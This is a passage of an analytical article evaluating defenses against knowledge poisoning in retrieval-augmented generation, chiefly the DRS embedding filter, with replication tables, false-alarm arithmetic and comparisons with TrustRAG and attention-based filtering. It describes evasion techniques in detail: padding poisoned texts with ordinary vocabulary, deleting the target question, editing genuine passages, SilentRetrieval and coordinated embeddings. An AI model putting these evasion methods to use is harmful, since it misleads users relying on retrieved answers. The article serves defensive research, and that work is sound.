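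In their own test, Kumar and Sahaym used corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. For each corpus, they ran the filter on the ten documents retrieved for each of 40 target questions. They took the Natural Questions texts from the creators of PoisonedRAG and generated the others from a template. The last column of the table shows the detection rate when the threshold is adjusted so that DRS flags 5% of clean documents.

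| Corpus | Detection rate | False positive rate | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| Natural Questions, target question removed from the poison | 7.0% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| Medical | 30.0% | 3.5% | 36.5% |
| Financial | 16.7% | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| Legal | 18.4% | 12.8% | 10.3% |

On Natural Questions, DRS caught fewer poisoned documents than a filter that flagged 5% of all documents at random, which would catch 5% of the poisoned ones. DRS scored poisoned documents above clean ones only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so no threshold would separate the two well.

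DRS did much better on the medical corpus, where a poisoned document scored higher than a clean one about 88% of the time. A looser threshold would catch more poisoned documents there but also raise more false alarms. *Semantic Chameleon*, discussed below, also treats attacks and defenses as dependent on the corpus.

A simple check outperformed DRS on all four corpora. Kumar and Sahaym searched each document for the wording of the target question, which PoisonedRAG's code places at the start of every planted text. On Natural Questions, this caught all the poisoned texts and flagged 2.5% of the clean ones. When they deleted the question from the poisoned texts, the check missed 88% of them, and 93% of the shortened texts still reached the top ten for their question, though fewer would in a corpus of millions. DRS's detection rate, already low, also fell by about half, which is consistent with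 the embedded question being part of what makes these documents unusual.

### Why padding defeats DRS

The poisoned medical texts were about 42 words long, much shorter than the clean documents. To find out how much this mattered, Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned texts to a normal length with three kinds of filler, leaving the false claims in place. Most of the padded texts were still retrieved.

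| Medical poison | Detection rate | Still retrieved for the target question |
|---|---|---|
| Padded with sentences from clean documents | 1.2% | 84% |
| Padded with the same sentences, words shuffled | 1.0% | 96% |
| Padded with made-up words | 39.5% | 97% |

DRS caught 30% of the unpadded texts. Padding them with real medical words, even in random order, cut detection to about 1%. Padding of the same length with made-up words raised detection, so length alone does not explain the drop. The likely explanation is that ordinary vocabulary moves a document's embedding closer to those of clean documents, and the false claim is too small a part of the text to offset this.

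The padding is a serious problem for DRS because an attacker can add it without knowing the filter, the retriever or the anchor set. The result does not quite refute the submission's theory, which concerns effective attacks, because Kumar and Sahaym measured whether the padded documents were retrieved, not whether a language model then repeated the false claim. Padding might make the model less likely to repeat the claim, although the claim itself was intact.

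Kumar and Sahaym's test may have put DRS at a disadvantage. They worked without the original code, used a small anchor set, and tried only one encoder. They also tested the filter on different questions from those used to build the anchor set. The ICML detector's anchor set covers the questions to be protected, which should make its estimate of normal variation more relevant. A fairer comparison would run both detectors on the same poisoned texts with the same anchor set.

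### The cost of false alarms

The share of flagged documents that are actually poisoned depends on how rare poison is. If a corpus holds P poisoned and N clean documents, and the filter has detection rate d and false positive rate f, that share is

dP / (dP + fN)

Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned passages to the textbook corpus of 126,000 clean ones. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the ICML detector would flag 5% of the clean passages, or 6,300, assuming the corpus resembles the anchor set. Even if it also flagged all 500 poisoned passages, they would make up only about 7% of the flagged passages. The table compares this with DRS at its nominal rate and at the rates Kumar and Sahaym measured on their medical corpus.

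| Assumed performance | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false positives, all poison caught | 6,300 | 500 | 7.4% |
| 1% false positives, all poison caught | 1,260 | 500 | 28.4% |
| 3.5% false positives, 30% of poison caught | 4,410 | 150 | 3.3% |

A person would need about 113 hours to review everything flagged in the first case, at one minute per document. Deleting flagged documents automatically would avoid that work but remove 5% of the textbook material. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4% for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

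The 5% figure is probably too low for a whole corpus, because much of the corpus will cover subjects missing from the anchor set. An operator could raise the threshold, but then more poisoned documents would go undetected.

### Screening only the retrieved documents

An operator can avoid most of this harm by applying the filter after retrieval. A document that is never retrieved then causes no false alarm, and a mistake removes a passage from one answer instead of deleting it from the corpus.

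Suppose a system retrieves ten documents, five of them poisoned. A filter that catches all five and flags 5% of clean documents would wrongly flag 0.25 documents on average, so about 95% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. But most questions are not under attack. When all ten documents are clean, the same filter would remove at least one about 40% of the time, if its errors were independent. If one question in 1,000 were attacked this way, only about 1% of all flagged documents would be poisoned. Losing a clean document is acceptable if the other nine still contain the answer, but not if it was the only good source.

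A filter at this stage can also compare the retrieved documents with the question and with each other. TrustRAG, for example, looks for clusters of very similar documents, which an attacker creates by planting five versions of the same claim. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on five clean and five poisoned Natural Questions texts per question. TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poisoned texts and 12.2% of the clean ones. It still removed 98% of the poisoned texts after the target question had been deleted from them.

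When the code for this approach instead received the five highest-ranked texts, nearly all of them poisoned, it removed all five for 84 of 100 questions. The user would not get the false answer, but the attacker would have cut the system off from its documents. An attacker who plants only one document per question also leaves no cluster for the code to find.

### When the anchor set is wrong

An anchor set can be unrepresentative from the start or become so over time. Suppose a hospital fits DRS before a new disease appears. The first articles about the disease may use terms and combinations of topics that are rare in the anchor set, so the filter could reject them, even though RAG is supposed to provide such updates. The operator would have to add trusted new documents to the anchor set regularly and refit the score whenever the encoder changes, because embeddings from different encoders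 are not comparable.

Kumar and Sahaym's false positive rates give some idea of the effect of a mismatch. DRS had a nominal rate of 1%, but it flagged an average of 10.3% of clean documents for new questions across the four corpora. The rate was lowest on the medical corpus and highest on Natural Questions, whose questions cover many unrelated subjects. Subject matter probably isn't the only cause, because the anchor sets were also small.

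A simple formula gives the size of the effect when the anchor set is itself poisoned. Suppose that poisoned documents lie δ standard deviations from the clean mean along some direction, with the same spread as clean ones, and make up a share ε of the anchor set. Their apparent distance from the mean, in standard deviations, becomes

(1 − ε)δ / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²)

With δ = 5, a contamination of 1% reduces the apparent distance to 4.4 standard deviations, which is still conspicuous. At 10%, it falls to 2.5. The measured variance in that direction also more than triples, so the direction may no longer rank among those with the lowest variance, in which case DRS would ignore it.

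### Attacks that look like clean documents

Xian and co-authors reportedly also built an attack that keeps a poisoned document's DRS score low. Their theory implies that this attack should be less successful, because a poisoned document must move along low-variance directions to be effective. If the attack still works nearly as well, low-variance shifts are a common side effect of poisoning and not a requirement. Kumar and Sahaym did not tune any attack against DRS, so a determined attacker could probably push detection below the rates they measured.

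They did test poison that imitates clean documents more closely. They edited genuine passages to change only the target fact and kept them about as long as clean documents. They cite *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), among others, for this editing approach. Their own trained detector, which uses text features as well as embeddings, then missed 95% of the poison on Natural Questions and all of it on the medical corpus. At least 86% of the poisoned documents were still retrieved. These figures are not for DRS, but they show how little evidence such a document leaves for any filter that examines its content.

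*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes a more elaborate attack on the same principle. It starts from a real passage that already ranks first for the target question, adjusts the wording while keeping it fluent, and adds a sentence with the false claim. Qian planted one such document per question. On a Natural Questions corpus of 361,000 passages, the planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, gave the attacker's answer for 57.5%. On MS MARCO, the figures were 81.3% and 54.8%. The planted documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, close to the 28.4 of clean passages.

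A fluent document could still have an unusual embedding, but an attack that starts with a clean passage also starts with a clean embedding. DRS would then have to detect the comparatively small change made by the edits and the extra sentence. The main version of the attack requires access to the retriever's parameters, although documents optimised on one retriever also reached the top ten results of other retrievers for 64.7% of questions on average. Qian found that combining defenses in retrieval and answer generation reduced the attack's success rate to 25.6% but made the system six times slower.

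Several planted documents can also work together. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) examines filters that, like DRS, screen documents as they enter a corpus. In a live index of 100,000 documents, a coordinated set of planted embeddings took an average of 9.9 of the ten retrieved slots. In a separate test with actual text, single documents got past the filter 67% of the time. The paper argues that screening on entry has a fundamental limit. Kumar and Sahaym say a filter can escape this limit by taking the user's question into account, which DRS does not do.

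An attacker could bias an answer with a set of accurate but one-sided passages, and there is no obvious reason for their embeddings to differ from those of other documents on the subject.

### Filtering by influence on the answer

If a document's content looks normal, a defender can instead examine its effect on the language model. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), which appeared at ICML 2026, does this with attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model generates the next one. Its filter uses these weights to score each retrieved passage. If a few poisoned passages control the answer, they must influence the model more than the clean passages, so the scores become uneven. The filter detects this unevenness and removes the passages likely to be causing it.

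This argument does not depend on how the attacker wrote the document or where its embedding lies. Padding a text with ordinary medical vocabulary might fool DRS, but the false claim still has to affect the answer. In the researchers' tests, the filter raised accuracy by up to about 20%. Attacks they then designed to hide the traces in the attention weights succeeded in up to 35% of cases, which is well below PoisonedRAG's success rate against an undefended system but still far too high for medical or financial use.

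Unlike DRS, the filter needs access to the model's internal weights, which companies that sell models through an interface usually do not provide, and it has to run for every question. Kumar and Sahaym's survey of published defenses lists false positive rates between 5% and 45% for the filter. Some false positives are to be expected, because a clean passage should also receive a large share of the attention if it is the only one that contains the answer. The filter also needs clean passages for comparison. When an attacker's texts fill every retrieved slot, as they often did in the original PoisonedRAG experiments, each may have a similar influence, so none will stand out.
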